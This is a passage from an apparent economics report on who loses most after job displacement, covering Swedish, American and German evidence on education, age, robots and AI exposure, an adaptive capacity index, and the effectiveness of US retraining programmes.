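Among displaced workers in Sweden, earnings losses were larger for those with less schooling at every age, and for older workers at every level of schooling. Young workers with at least a bachelor's degree lost less than 10% of their earnings in the first year, while the oldest workers who had not finished upper secondary school lost over 40%. Schooling and age each made a difference of roughly 10 to 20 percentage points when the other was held constant.

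Athey and colleagues used a generalised random forest to find out who loses most when many characteristics vary together. This machine-learning method repeatedly splits workers by one characteristic, such as age or industry, using the split that produces the largest difference in losses, until the groups are small. It then averages the results of 2,000 such sortings. The team predicted the losses in each closure using only data from other closures, so a group's predicted loss could not simply reflect what happened at its own workplace.

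The tenth of workers with the largest predicted losses actually lost 46% of their earnings in the first year, and the tenth with the smallest predicted losses lost 5.9%. Over seven years, the first group lost a total of 1.98 years' pay and the second lost 0.36.

Losses also varied widely among workers of the same age and schooling. Athey and colleagues divided the workers into 80 groups by age and schooling. In nearly every group, the model identified a quarter who lost more than the average displaced worker and a quarter who lost less. The hardest-hit quarter of 30-year-old graduates lost more than the least affected quarter of 55-year-olds with only compulsory schooling. Much of the variation within groups was associated with industry and location.

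The workers with the largest losses had less schooling, but they also had longer tenure and more routine jobs. More of them worked in manufacturing and lived in rural areas with high unemployment. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference in losses between education groups is due to schooling itself. Athey and colleagues treat the loss within each education group as an effect of displacement, but they do not claim that education causes the differences between groups.

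### Larger pay cuts for American graduates

Braga (2018), in *Earnings dynamics*, found that more educated Americans suffer greater wage losses after displacement. Manning and Aguirre give the figures as 20% for people with a bachelor's degree and 3% for high school dropouts. Braga used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, which follows a single generation of Americans who were in their teens or early twenties that year.

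Age is unlikely to explain why the results differ. A survey of one generation may include few displacements late in life, when Swedes with little schooling lost most. But less educated Swedes also lost more than more educated ones when they were young, so leaving out older workers would narrow the Swedish gap without reversing it.

The choice of outcome probably matters more. Braga measured wages, which only people with a job have. Athey and colleagues measured annual earnings and counted people without work as earning zero. If everyone would otherwise have kept working the same hours, the two are related as follows:

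earnings loss = 1 − q × (1 − w)

Here q is the share of displaced workers who have a job again, and w is the average pay cut among them. The table combines the American wage losses with invented re-employment rates:

| | Graduates | High-school dropouts |
|---|---|---|
| Have a job again (q, invented) | 90% | 60% |
| Pay cut for those with a job (w) | 20% | 3% |
| Average earnings loss | 28% | 42% |

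In this example, graduates take much larger pay cuts, but dropouts lose more on average because so many of them have no pay. With these pay cuts, dropouts lose more whenever their re-employment rate is below about 82% (0.80/0.97) of the graduates' rate.

In the Swedish sample, losses in the hardest-hit tenths came mainly from people having no work. More moderate losses came partly from moves out of well-paid jobs into worse-paid ones. Time without work tends to account for more of the loss in Europe than in the United States, where lower pay in the new job accounts for more of it.

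Wage studies can also understate losses among less educated workers because they leave out people who don't return to work. Suppose ten dropouts each earned $100 a day before losing their jobs. Six find new jobs that pay $97 on average, while the other four can find only jobs that pay $70 and stay at home. The measured pay cut is 3%, but it would have been about 14% if all ten had taken the jobs available. Athey and colleagues did not use wages as an outcome for this reason. Matching makes displaced workers similar to the comparison group before the closure, but those who find work again may differ from that group.

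Sweden and the United States differ in many other ways, so the outcome may not explain the whole conflict. Still, Brazilian wage data also point to larger losses for educated workers. *The Costs of Displacement in Brazil* reports that long-serving workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs earned about 20% less a month in the long term, and that more educated employees of large firms accounted for this result.

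Graduates can lose a larger share of their pay than other workers and still earn more. A graduate whose pay falls by 20% from $80,000 still earns $64,000, while someone whose pay falls by 3% from $35,000 earns $33,950. The second worker may need more help if a government is worried about poverty, but the graduate's pay cut may matter more if it is worried about mortgage defaults or lost tax revenue.

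Taxes and benefits offset 71% of the fall in earnings for the tenth of Swedes with the largest predicted losses, compared with about half for the half of workers with smaller predicted losses. Athey and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.37, between workers' predicted losses in earnings and in disposable income. Large losses of disposable income were relatively more common among people with higher incomes. Protection for the hardest-hit workers weakened over the period because Sweden left its benefit limits largely unchanged while wages rose. Two countries with equally educated workers could therefore differ considerably in how much income a displaced worker loses.

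### Why graduates' pay might fall further

Manning and Aguirre attribute the larger American pay cuts to firm-specific training. An insurance company may spend years teaching a graduate its own products and systems, and most of that knowledge is useless to a hospital. Workers with less of this training therefore have less to lose when they are displaced.

Braga's explanation is that employers cannot observe ability directly, so they infer it from signals such as degrees and layoffs. They assume graduates are capable and give them more training early in their careers. If a graduate loses her job, other employers may conclude that she is less able than her degree suggested. A dropout's layoff changes their opinion less because they expected less of him.

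If software replaces a whole department, losing a job there is weak evidence of low ability, so the part of the pay cut that comes from employers suspecting low ability should shrink. The part that comes from the loss of specific skills would remain, and it could grow if other firms buy the same software and no longer need those skills either.

The signalling explanation might also account for some of the difference between Sweden and the United States, because the Swedish study covers only closures. In a closure even the best employees lose their jobs, so future employers have less reason to think badly of them. If Braga is right, graduates should lose less in closures than in layoffs where the employer chose whom to dismiss.

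Job loss can also cause psychological harm, which earnings and wages do not measure. Manning and Aguirre cite Mandemakers and Monden, who found that more educated people suffered less psychological distress after losing a job because they had better prospects of finding another. Berchick and colleagues found that education reduced symptoms of depression after job loss, but that people from more prestigious occupations were more vulnerable to these symptoms.

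### Who finds work again in the United States

The 2026 summary of the American survey of displaced workers, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, does not report re-employment by education. It does report it by occupation, which is a rough substitute because most professional jobs require a degree. These are the rates for people who had held their job for at least three years and lost it between 2023 and 2025:

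| Group | Working again in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| **By occupation lost** | |
| Sales and office | 69.2% |
| Natural resources, construction and maintenance | 67.4% |
| Management and professional | 65.3% |
| Production and transport | 65.3% |
| Service | 65.2% |
| **By age** | |
| 25 to 54 | 72.9% |
| 55 to 64 | 57.3% |
| 65 and over | 38.6% |

Managers and professionals were no more likely to be working again than factory or service workers, and the Bureau describes the rates for all five occupational groups as little different. The gap between workers aged 25 to 54 and those aged 55 to 64 was almost 16 points. Region and industry also seem to matter more than occupation. Re-employment ranged from about 60% to 73% across the country's nine regions, and from 55% for people who had worked in leisure and hospitality to 77% for those from the information industry.

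These are simple averages, so they do not rule out a benefit from education. Professionals can often afford a longer search, so a low re-employment rate may partly reflect waiting for a good offer. Some people also had almost three years to find work, while others had only a few weeks. If professional layoffs became more common towards the end of 2025, more of the professionals would still have been looking in January. The unemployed share of displaced workers from professional and related occupations did rise, to 20.4%.

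More educated workers have also been less likely to lose their jobs in the first place. Shiro and Butcher (2022) found that from 1989 to 2019, American workers without a bachelor's degree were 67% more likely to be displaced than workers with one. Under the formula p × L, graduates would therefore have had the larger expected loss only if their average loss per displacement was more than 1.67 times that of non-graduates. The American pay cuts differ by more than that, but they compare graduates with dropouts rather than with all non-graduates, and they leave out people who found no work.

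In Sweden, the workers with the smallest predicted losses also had a 40% lower risk of displacement than those with the largest. These findings are from before language models, when less educated workers did more of the work that machines could take over. Exposure to AI now tends to rise with education, so this difference in risk may not last.

### Education beside age, industry and place

One way to see how much schooling reveals about future losses is to use it to pick out the people who will lose most. Athey and colleagues tried this on closures that they had set aside from the rest of the analysis. They selected 5% of the workers by various rules and measured what those workers went on to lose. In the last column, 0% means no better than a random choice and 100% means as good as the full model:

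| Rule for selecting 5% of workers | Average earnings loss | Improvement over chance, relative to the full model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22% | 0% |
| Manufacturing workers, at random | 33% | 39% |
| Least schooling | 39% | 60% |
| Oldest | 43% | 75% |
| Oldest, or least educated, in manufacturing | 46% | 86% |
| Full model with all characteristics | 50% | 100% |

Schooling alone is useful for predicting displaced workers' losses, but age is a better predictor. Combining either with a single fact about the worker's industry gives predictions close to those of the full model. This supports using education to judge who is at risk within a country, as long as it is not the only measure.

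A program searched all the characteristics for the best two-characteristic rule and chose age and how routine a person's job was. To select about a tenth of the workers, the rule included everyone older than 59, and those aged 51 to 58 whose jobs were among the most routine fifth. The program probably left out schooling because people in routine jobs tend to have less of it, so the rule already contained much of the same information.

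How much a worker's own characteristics affect her losses also depends on her industry and location. In Sweden's most favourable combinations of industry and location, vulnerable workers lost somewhat more than their colleagues from the same closure, and in the least favourable they lost much more. Workers with good prospects had fairly small losses in either case. If schooling contributes to those prospects, it may be most valuable where jobs are scarce.

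Graduates still depend on the local labour market. Research on firm closures by Moretti and Yi, cited by Manning and Aguirre, found that larger labour markets improve re-employment, especially for college graduates and people with specialised skills. A biochemist who loses her job in a small town may have no other employer within commuting distance, while a shop assistant may have several. Moving could solve this, but in Sweden displacement had almost no effect on whether people went to work in another area, even among those with the best prospects.

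### When the old occupation requires new skills

Most displacement studies cover closures whose cause is unknown or unrelated to technology. Technology can still make a displaced worker's losses worse, because she has to look for work in an occupation that has changed since she was last hired.

In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) use the skills that employers ask for in nearly all online job advertisements to estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. If displaced workers lose $10,000 a year on average, about $4,500 of that would be due to technological change.

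A machinist who has used the same equipment for 15 years may find, when his plant closes, that new machinist jobs require him to program computer-controlled machines. If he cannot, he may take a warehouse job that uses some of his skills but pays less for them. Braxton and Taska report that their results come mainly from workers like him, who leave the occupations most exposed to technological change.

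Exposure can therefore raise L as well as p. Computers made losing his job more costly for the machinist, even though they were not the reason he lost it. His old employer may have been paying him well for skills that no other firm wanted, and nobody would have noticed while the plant stayed open.

A degree may help workers learn what new jobs require, as Nelson and Phelps would predict. But graduates in technical subjects often work in occupations where, as Deming and Noray found, older skills soon become obsolete. Braxton and Taska's estimate concerns occupations, so it does not show which effect is stronger. It also relies on the assumption that new job requirements reflect technological change, but employers may ask for more skills simply because they have plenty of applicants.

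Older American data fit the idea that technology reduces the value of specific skills. *Training, technological changes, and displacement* combines data on training with surveys of displaced workers to explain why technological change displaced many older workers in the 1990s. Firms had been paying these workers more for their firm-specific skills. Once new technology made those skills less valuable, it was no longer profitable to keep the workers, who had more pay to lose than other displaced workers.

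Manning and Aguirre report that Neffke and colleagues found that displaced workers who moved to jobs demanding more skills caught up within seven years with what they would have earned had they not been displaced, while those who moved to less demanding jobs never did. Education could help displaced workers by qualifying them for more demanding jobs, though the people who get such jobs may have had better prospects from the start.

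### Robots in German factories

Robots allow a more direct test of automation, because researchers know which industries installed them. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, studied 402 German local labour markets from 1994 to 2014. They had no local robot counts, so they estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries. If car makers employed 10% of an area's workers and the car industry added 100 robots per 1,000 workers nationally, the area's estimated exposure from that industry would be 10 robots per 1,000 workers. They used robot installations in the same industries in other rich countries to separate automation from other German trends.

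Each robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and about two more jobs elsewhere, mostly in services that firms buy from other firms. Total employment hardly changed. The next table divides the effect on manufacturing between groups of workers. The figures are percentage points of growth in manufacturing employment over the 20 years, for each extra robot per 1,000 workers:

| Manufacturing workers in 2014 | Effect of robots |
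|---|---|
| At the same plant as in 1994 | +0.17 |
| At a different manufacturing plant in the area | −0.25 |
| Entered the labour market after 1994 | −0.25 |
| Came from other sectors, other areas or non-employment | −0.14 |
| Total | −0.47 |

Robots made existing workers more likely to stay with their employer. About three-quarters of this increase came from workers who moved to a different occupation at the same plant, and the new occupations tended to be better paid and less routine. The increase was twice as large in areas with strong unions, so firms may have kept workers partly because dismissing them was difficult.

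Young people who had not yet started work in 1994 accounted for more than half of the fall in manufacturing jobs, and they mostly found jobs in services instead. With a more demanding method of calculating the margin of error, the overall fall in manufacturing jobs is no longer statistically significant, but the rise in people staying at their plant still is.

Dauth and colleagues also followed individual manufacturing workers who were aged 22 to 44 in 1994 and had at least two years' tenure. Their average earnings up to 2014 hardly changed with exposure to robots. Those who stayed at their plant gained, but those who had to leave their plant or industry had significant losses and did not easily recover. The effects were much the same for workers with and without tertiary education.

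This result covers all workers whose industry installed robots, including those who kept their jobs, so it is closer to the expected loss p × L than to L alone. Most of these workers did not have to leave, so a degree could have helped those who did without changing the average much. Still, the graduate share would have been of little use to a government trying to predict which of these workers robots would harm.

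Outcomes differed more clearly by occupation. Managers and technical scientists gained from robots, while workers in routine jobs such as operating machines did less well. An earlier version of the study, *German Robots*, also found that losses fell mainly on machine operators with medium skills. Both versions found that workers exposed to robots were more likely to stay with their employer, but the earlier one concluded that those who stayed accepted lower wages in return, while the later one found that they gained.

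Young Germans responded to automation by studying for longer. For each extra robot per 1,000 workers, the share of workers aged 30 or under with a university degree rose by about 0.11 percentage points, and the share with an apprenticeship fell by 0.09. In an area with 10 extra robots per 1,000 workers, that means about one more graduate per 100 young workers. Automation can therefore raise education levels, as well as being affected by them. An analyst comparing German areas in 2014 might find more young graduates where there were more robots and conclude that education had prepared those areas for automation, when some of the education came afterwards.

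Not all firm-level studies agree with the German result. *Automatic Reaction* (Bessen and colleagues, 2019) examined workers at Dutch firms that automate. According to Dauth and colleagues' summary, it found that older workers in particular were more likely to leave firms that had invested in automation. Both results could be right, because the Dutch study covers more technologies than industrial robots and the German sample of individual workers includes nobody over 44 at the start.

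Results on less educated workers also vary between countries. Acemoglu and colleagues (2026) cite studies by Bonfiglioli and colleagues and by Barth and colleagues that estimate negative effects of robots on these workers, and work by Aghion and colleagues that finds positive effects on employment. Robots reduce employment in some firms and increase it in others, so the results may depend on whether researchers study the firms that bought robots or the whole economy, including competitors that lost business to those firms.

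### When a whole profession loses work

Most of this evidence comes from job losses that were small relative to the surrounding economy. The Swedish sample has fewer than nine displaced workers per closure on average. An accountant who loses her job along with a few colleagues can apply to every other employer in her field. If AI reduced the need for accountants everywhere at once, she would be competing with thousands of other accountants for fewer jobs, and her accounting degree would give her no advantage over them.

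Dauth and colleagues note that robots in Germany did not trigger mass layoffs either, which limited the harm to the rest of the local economy. Freund and Mann argue that automation has historically changed the tasks within jobs long before it eliminated the jobs. AI may do the same, and if so, the German workers who moved to new tasks at their old plants would be a better guide to its effects than displaced Swedish workers. But Liu and Papanikolaou (2025) point out that there is still little systematic evidence on how technology affects long-run demand for labour.

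The standard method would also work less well if AI affected a whole profession, because it compares displaced workers with workers the shock has not affected. Suppose accountants earn $80,000 before AI reduces demand for their work. Those who lose their jobs end up earning $56,000, and competition lowers the pay of those who keep their jobs to $68,000. A study that compared the two groups would estimate the displacement loss at $12,000, or 15% of original pay, when the displaced accountants had lost $24,000, or 30%. It would record no loss for the accountants who kept their jobs.

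The method also leaves out people whom nobody hires. Young Germans who would once have gone into factories found work in a growing service sector, and more education helped them move away from the work that robots were taking over. Employers have recently hired fewer young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, many of which are in services. It is less clear what young graduates should now study to move away from work that AI may take over.

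## Measures based on savings, age, location and retraining

In Sweden, displaced workers' age predicted their losses better than their schooling did, and their industry and location also mattered. A readiness measure could therefore use such characteristics directly. Manning and Aguirre's adaptive capacity index does so for American occupations. It estimates how well workers in each occupation could cope with losing their jobs, based on their savings, how easily their skills transfer to other jobs, how many jobs are nearby, and how many of the workers are 55 or over. The index covers 356 occupations, which employ 95.9% of American workers.

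### How the adaptive capacity index works

Savings let people pay their bills while they look for a suitable job. The index uses net liquid wealth, which excludes the value of homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracts unsecured debts such as credit-card balances. Manning and Aguirre use the logarithm of each occupation's median, so an increase from $1,000 to $10,000 counts as much as one from $10,000 to $100,000.

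Skill transferability is an occupation's average similarity to all other occupations, based on O*NET's ratings of skills and work activities. Two occupations that rely on the same skills to the same degree have a similarity of 1. The average gives more weight to large occupations and to growing ones. Skill transferability is roughly the opposite of the Swiss measure of how specific an occupation is.

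transferability = Σ (jobs in j × growth factor of j × similarity to j) / Σ (jobs in j × growth factor of j)

The growth factor is 1 plus the growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for occupation j between 2024 and 2034.

Suppose a payroll clerk could move only to bookkeeping or care work. Bookkeeping has a similarity of 0.9 to the clerk's job, and its 60 jobs are projected to shrink by 10% to 54. Care work has a similarity of 0.5, and its 40 jobs are projected to grow by 20% to 48. The clerk's transferability is the average similarity weighted by projected jobs, (54 × 0.9 + 48 × 0.5) / (54 + 48), or 0.71. Manning and Aguirre cite research by Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston in which a ten-point increase in transferability was associated with earnings losses 1% to 4% smaller.

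The location part of the score is the number of workers per square mile in the urban areas where people in an occupation live. It counts all workers, so a biochemist in a crowded city gets a high value even if only one local employer hires biochemists. The last part is the share of workers aged 55 or over, and a larger share lowers the score. Farber found that displaced American workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44.

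The four parts have different units, so Manning and Aguirre express each one as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for all workers. They reverse the sign for age, average the four numbers and convert the result to a percentile. A score of 75 means an occupation's average worker has more adaptive capacity than 75% of American workers.

Manning and Aguirre's measure does not include education. They describe education as a common stand-in for skills, which are hard to measure directly, and note that studies disagree about whether educated workers lose less. They chose components with good evidence and available data. Education probably still affects the scores indirectly, because graduates tend to have more savings and often work in large cities.

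### Financial analysts and office clerks

Exposure to AI and adaptive capacity tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.502. The quarter of workers in the most exposed occupations comprises 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million have above-median adaptive capacity and 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter. If exposure and adaptive capacity were unrelated, the figures would be about 18.6 million and 9.3 million.

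Most of those 6.1 million people do clerical and administrative work, and 86% are women, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They make up a larger share of workers in university towns and state capitals, where big institutions employ many office staff. But the share varies fairly little, from 3.1% to 5.2% in nine out of ten urban areas.

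Two occupations with the same exposure show why the index can be useful:

| | Financial and investment analysts | General office clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to AI | 50% | 50% |
| Adaptive capacity (percentile) | 99 | 22 |
| Workers | 341,000 | 2.5 million |

Analysts and clerks look equally at risk by exposure alone. If AI displaced 5% of each group, about 17,000 analysts and 125,000 clerks would lose their jobs, and the index implies that the clerks would find it much harder to recover. A government with limited money for displaced workers might reasonably help the clerks first.

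The index uses percentiles, which give an order but not the size of the differences. A score of 22 could therefore mean a slightly larger loss than a score of 99 or a much larger one. Using the index in the formula p × L would require evidence on how many dollars of earnings correspond to each point.

### Weights, averages and shrinking occupations

Manning and Aguirre weight the four parts equally for simplicity, but acknowledge that some may matter more than others. The parts do not influence the ranking equally, because occupations with many older workers also tend to have more savings, and the two partly cancel out. Their published correlations imply that the combined average correlates at about 0.67 with savings, 0.64 with transferability and 0.63 with local density, but only about 0.25 with the age of the workforce. Age therefore has the least influence, although it was one of the best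 predictors of losses in Sweden.

Savings also account for much of the reassuring link between exposure and capacity. Leaving them out lowers the correlation from 0.50 to about 0.30. The link stays positive in every version Manning and Aguirre tried, but its strength depends on how much weight savings are given.

Whether savings help people recover from job loss depends on what recovery means. Savings clearly protect living standards, but there is less evidence that they lead to better jobs. Manning and Aguirre cite a study by Card and colleagues in which severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search for longer but did not noticeably raise their later wages.

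In the survey of displaced American workers, managers and professionals were slightly less likely to be working again than people who had lost sales and office jobs. Longer searches could be part of the reason. The index implies the opposite order, averaging 73 for professional and managerial occupations and 36 for administrative support. The survey groups are broad and the gap is small, so this is only weak evidence against the index, but it does suggest that the index would predict financial hardship better than it would predict who finds work.

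The index also measures occupations only relative to one another, so their ranking would hardly change if every household lost half its savings. The 37.1 million highly exposed workers are by definition about a quarter of the workforce, so their number would stay the same even if AI became able to do twice as many tasks. The exposure scores date from 2023, and Lund and colleagues compare them to a rear-view mirror because an index of AI capabilities has since risen by about 26%.

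Transferability has a more serious flaw if AI affects several related occupations at once. Suppose, in the example above, AI eliminated half the jobs in both bookkeeping and care work. The growth factors would be equal and cancel out, so the payroll clerk's transferability would rise from 0.71 to 0.74 even though half the jobs she could move to had gone. The formula measures how similar the remaining jobs are to hers, not how many remain. Manning and colleagues warn that their evidence comes mostly from local job losses, and that the number of available jobs may matter more than workers' characteristics if AI affects a whole cluster of occupations.

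An occupation's average can also misrepresent the people in it. Manning and colleagues compare a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco who has worked in several industries with a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market. Both get the occupation's score of 99. *Navigating the skill diversity frontier* (2026) measures individual workers' skills from their LinkedIn profiles and follows outcomes such as promotion and moves to less exposed occupations. Someone who adds a skill to a profile may have learned it years ago, so the analysis controls for how often people update their profiles.

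Nobody has yet tested the adaptive capacity index against what happened to people who lost their jobs to AI. Researchers could first study workers displaced for other reasons, check whether those from low-scoring occupations lose more than those from high-scoring ones, and use the results to choose better weights for the index. Manning and Aguirre suggest that the machine-learning method from the Swedish study could supply these weights.

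### What American retraining programmes do

Savings, age and location are hard for a government to change quickly, so policies for displaced workers often rely on retraining. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index gives countries credit for retraining. In the United States, the main public retraining programmes operate under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) analysed about 23 million periods of participation, mostly between 2017 and 2023.

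Only 4.5% of participants received formal training, while most got lighter help such as careers advice and job matching. Among people with records of their jobs before and after the programme, 45% returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation. Such a programme can help people find work, but it does not move many of them away from jobs that machines may take over.

Those who did train often changed occupations. Before training, their most common jobs were customer service representative and cashier. Afterwards, 16% drove lorries and about 10% were nurses. These jobs involve little of the text-based work that language models do well, though self-driving vehicles could threaten lorry drivers' jobs.

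Establishing whether the training raised their pay is harder. People often enrol just after a fall in earnings, known to economists as the Ashenfelter dip, and their earnings might have recovered anyway. If a cashier normally earns $6,000 a quarter, drops to $3,000 before enrolling and earns $6,000 again a year later, someone who simply compared her pay before and after the training would conclude that the training had doubled it.

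In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) compared trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. They matched 108,215 periods of training between 2012 and 2023 to people who had left the programme in the same year, came from the same broad group of occupations and had similar exposure to AI, then compared earnings in the three quarters after the programme. Caseworkers decide who may train, which the paper treats as a partly random element in the selection.

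Trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470 (roughly 14%) more per quarter than their matches. This gain was about 25% smaller than that of trainees from less exposed occupations. People who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained less, about $1,040. In a revised version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the quarterly gain for workers from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to moves into less exposed work.

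These findings are encouraging for the workers who rank lowest on the adaptive capacity index. An interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025) lists office clerks, customer service representatives and cashiers among the most common highly exposed occupations in the study. But the largest gains came when employers were unusually short of staff, and three quarters is too short to show whether they last. The main sample also includes only people with earnings in every quarter, although including the others barely changed the results.

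Jacobs and Canedy reached a less favourable conclusion from the same national records. They gave each participant a score from −1 to 1, based equally on changes in pay and moves to less routine tasks. Trainees scored 0.009 lower than matched participants who had not trained. The different outcome measure explains some of the disagreement, since someone can earn more in an equally routine job. However, a large rise in pay should still have increased the score.

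Jacobs and Canedy chose their comparison group by matching people on previous pay and local workforce board. Hyman and colleagues did not match on previous pay but found that it was similar in both groups. Neither study could match people on motivation. Jacobs and Canedy could calculate scores for only about 1% of participants, because most records lack occupations or earnings, so their result may not represent the whole programme.

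### Sector-based training and apprenticeships

Training may work better if employers help design it. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, 71% of apprentices and of people whose training was customised for an employer had a positive score, compared with 58% of participants who did not train. Apprentices also scored 0.038 higher than their matches, but they may have been stronger candidates to begin with, because an employer had to choose them. The two groups also still differed in education and employment after matching. Only about 2% of training under the act involved an apprenticeship in 2023–24.

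Randomised trials avoid much of this problem by allocating places by lottery. Several have tested sector-based programmes, which train people for jobs that local employers want to fill in a particular industry, such as health care or information technology. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews such trials among low-wage workers and reports lasting earnings gains of more than 10%. Participants gained mainly by moving into better-paid industries and occupations. However, the programmes screen applicants before the lottery, so a government that offered the same courses to everyone who lost a job should expect smaller gains.

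Trade Adjustment Assistance is a closer comparison for mass displacement, because it offered training and income support to Americans who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some were stricter than others. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) used this difference to compare similar workers who did and did not receive help. Those who received it earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but by the tenth year they no longer earned more than the others. A study that measured earnings only in the first year or only in the tenth would therefore have missed most or all of the benefit.

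### Effects over time

Evidence from other countries also suggests that training takes time to pay off. Card, Kluve and Weber (2015), in *What Works?*, combined 857 estimates from 207 evaluations of programmes for unemployed people. About half of the estimates concerned training, and the rest covered job-search help, subsidised jobs and combinations of these. The table gives the effects of all these programmes together:

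| Time since the programme ended | Mean effect on employment, percentage points | Median effect | Share of estimates significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | +1.6 | +1.0 | 40% |
| 1–2 years | +5.4 | +3.0 | 52% |
| More than 2 years | +8.7 | +4.9 | 61% |

The employment rate of American men with a two-year college degree is about ten percentage points higher than that of men who stopped after high school.

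The figures overstate how much the effects grow, because different studies contribute to each row. When Card and colleagues followed the same programmes over time, effects rose between the first and second periods, mainly for training, but hardly changed after that. The effects of training are slow to appear because people look for work less while they are on a course. Job-search help has similar effects early and late.

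Effects also vary with the state of the labour market, but researchers disagree about the direction. Card and colleagues found larger effects in recessions, while Hyman and colleagues found larger effects when employers were short of staff. Hyman and colleagues' American result comes from a single unusual period after the pandemic. Card and colleagues' international result covers many recessions, but also many kinds of programme. The disagreement matters because a wave of automation could itself weaken demand for workers.

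### Who enrols and who gains

Prior education predicts enrolment, but the direction depends on the kind of training. Across OECD countries, adults with weak basic skills train less than others, but the pattern reverses in American public programmes, which give priority to disadvantaged people. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, the share of people with lower educational attainment was 4.7 percentage points higher among trainees than among other participants. About 62% of trainees had low incomes, compared with 20% of other participants.

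Less educated participants were also more likely to improve their position, whether or not they trained. About 60% of those with a high-school diploma or less had a positive score, compared with 51% of those with a bachelor's degree and 49% of those with an advanced degree. But someone who has lost a well-paid job with few routine tasks has little room to improve on it. When Jacobs and Canedy controlled for previous occupation, industry and location, people with degrees had better odds of a positive score.

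Age had a clearer relationship with success. The share with a positive score was 65% at ages 20 to 24 and 47% at ages 60 to 64, and Card and colleagues also found smaller average effects for older workers. Retraining therefore seems to help least in the age group that tends to lose most after displacement, so offering more courses may not make up for the ageing of a country's workforce.

### When too many people need training at once

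Most evaluations also leave out the effects on people who did not take part. If a course helps one unemployed clerk get a job that another clerk would have got, the evaluation counts this as a success even though total employment is the same. Card and colleagues found few studies that measured these effects.

Training places can also run out. *Too fast to adjust* (November 2026) models a retraining system with a limited number of places each year. In its main scenario, the system has just enough places for the busiest year of a slow transition, when 2.625% of the workforce lose their jobs. If AI spreads faster, queues form, and the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% to 26%.

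Each additional displaced worker also lengthens the retraining queue for everyone else. In the model, the cost to other people is 1.29 years of average earnings at the busiest point of the slow transition. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly governments and firms can add retraining places. Still, they draw attention to the number of people a country could retrain in a year, which readiness indices leave out.

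Jacobs and Canedy report that about 200,000 people a year in the United States receive public training vouchers under the programmes for disadvantaged adults and dislocated workers. Employers displaced about 2.5 million Americans a year between 2023 and 2025, so even if every voucher went to a displaced worker, only about 8% of displaced workers would get one. Recipients would have to choose from more than 75,000 courses with no comparable data on results.

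Jacobs and Canedy conclude that the existing American retraining system may be poorly suited to large technological transitions. They say this applies to the current programmes, which many researchers consider underfunded and too complex, not to retraining in general.

### Income support, job-search help and employer training

Income support reduces harm even if it does not raise future earnings. Manning and Aguirre cite research by Andersen and colleagues, which found that households in Denmark cut their spending by about 30% of the income they lost after displacement. More generous benefits could reduce that cut, but a measure of displacement loss based on earnings would not record the improvement.

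Evidence that benefits help people find better jobs is mixed. A nine-week extension of unemployment insurance in Austria raised wages in the next job by 0.5%, while a study of extensions in Germany found that they lowered wages. Lump-sum payments may do more for job security. Figueiredo and colleagues found that displacement reduced workers' chances of having a permanent job by 19% within a year, but by significantly less among those who received a lump sum.

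Wage insurance pays people only once they have a new job. If a worker who earned $50,000 accepts a job at $40,000, the scheme might pay half the difference, or $5,000 a year, for a limited period. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered wage insurance to older workers. Jacobs and Canedy cite evidence that it increased employment soon after job loss and total earnings in the long run. Wage insurance could therefore suit people in their fifties, who often gain little from retraining.

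Job-search help is cheaper than a long course and works sooner. Card and colleagues found that it was relatively more successful for disadvantaged people, while training tended to do more for the long-term unemployed. A country that wants to limit short and long spells of unemployment probably needs both, although neither creates vacancies.

Employers can also retrain people before they lose their jobs. The German workers who moved to new tasks when robots arrived never appeared in the displacement statistics. Hyman and colleagues cite a survey in which firms that adopted AI were retraining staff faster than they were changing headcount. Retraining by employers may be the least costly form of adaptation, but it does not reach people whose employers decide not to keep them, or young people whom nobody has hired.

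These policies could supply better readiness measures than the opinion surveys in the AI Preparedness Index. A government could report what share of displaced workers receive income support, how much of their lost pay it replaces, how many training places are free, and how much more participants earn than similar people who did not take part. Lund and colleagues recommend preparing for several possibilities instead of trying to predict which jobs AI will affect. They suggest agreeing in advance which changes in the data would trigger a response, such as extra training places if displacement passed a set level.

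Few countries publish enough evidence to calculate such measures. Germany accounts for 253 of the 857 estimates that Card and colleagues collected, Denmark for 115, Sweden for 66, the United States for 57 and France for 42, together 62% of the total. Only about a tenth of the studies come from outside the OECD. A large number of studies does not guarantee strong designs, since none of the estimates from Germany, Austria or Switzerland came from a randomised trial.

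The United States has detailed earnings records for people in its programmes, but local boards can choose whether to report participants' occupations. Hyman and colleagues had occupations for only 22% of training periods, so for most trainees the data don't show whether they moved to work less exposed to AI.
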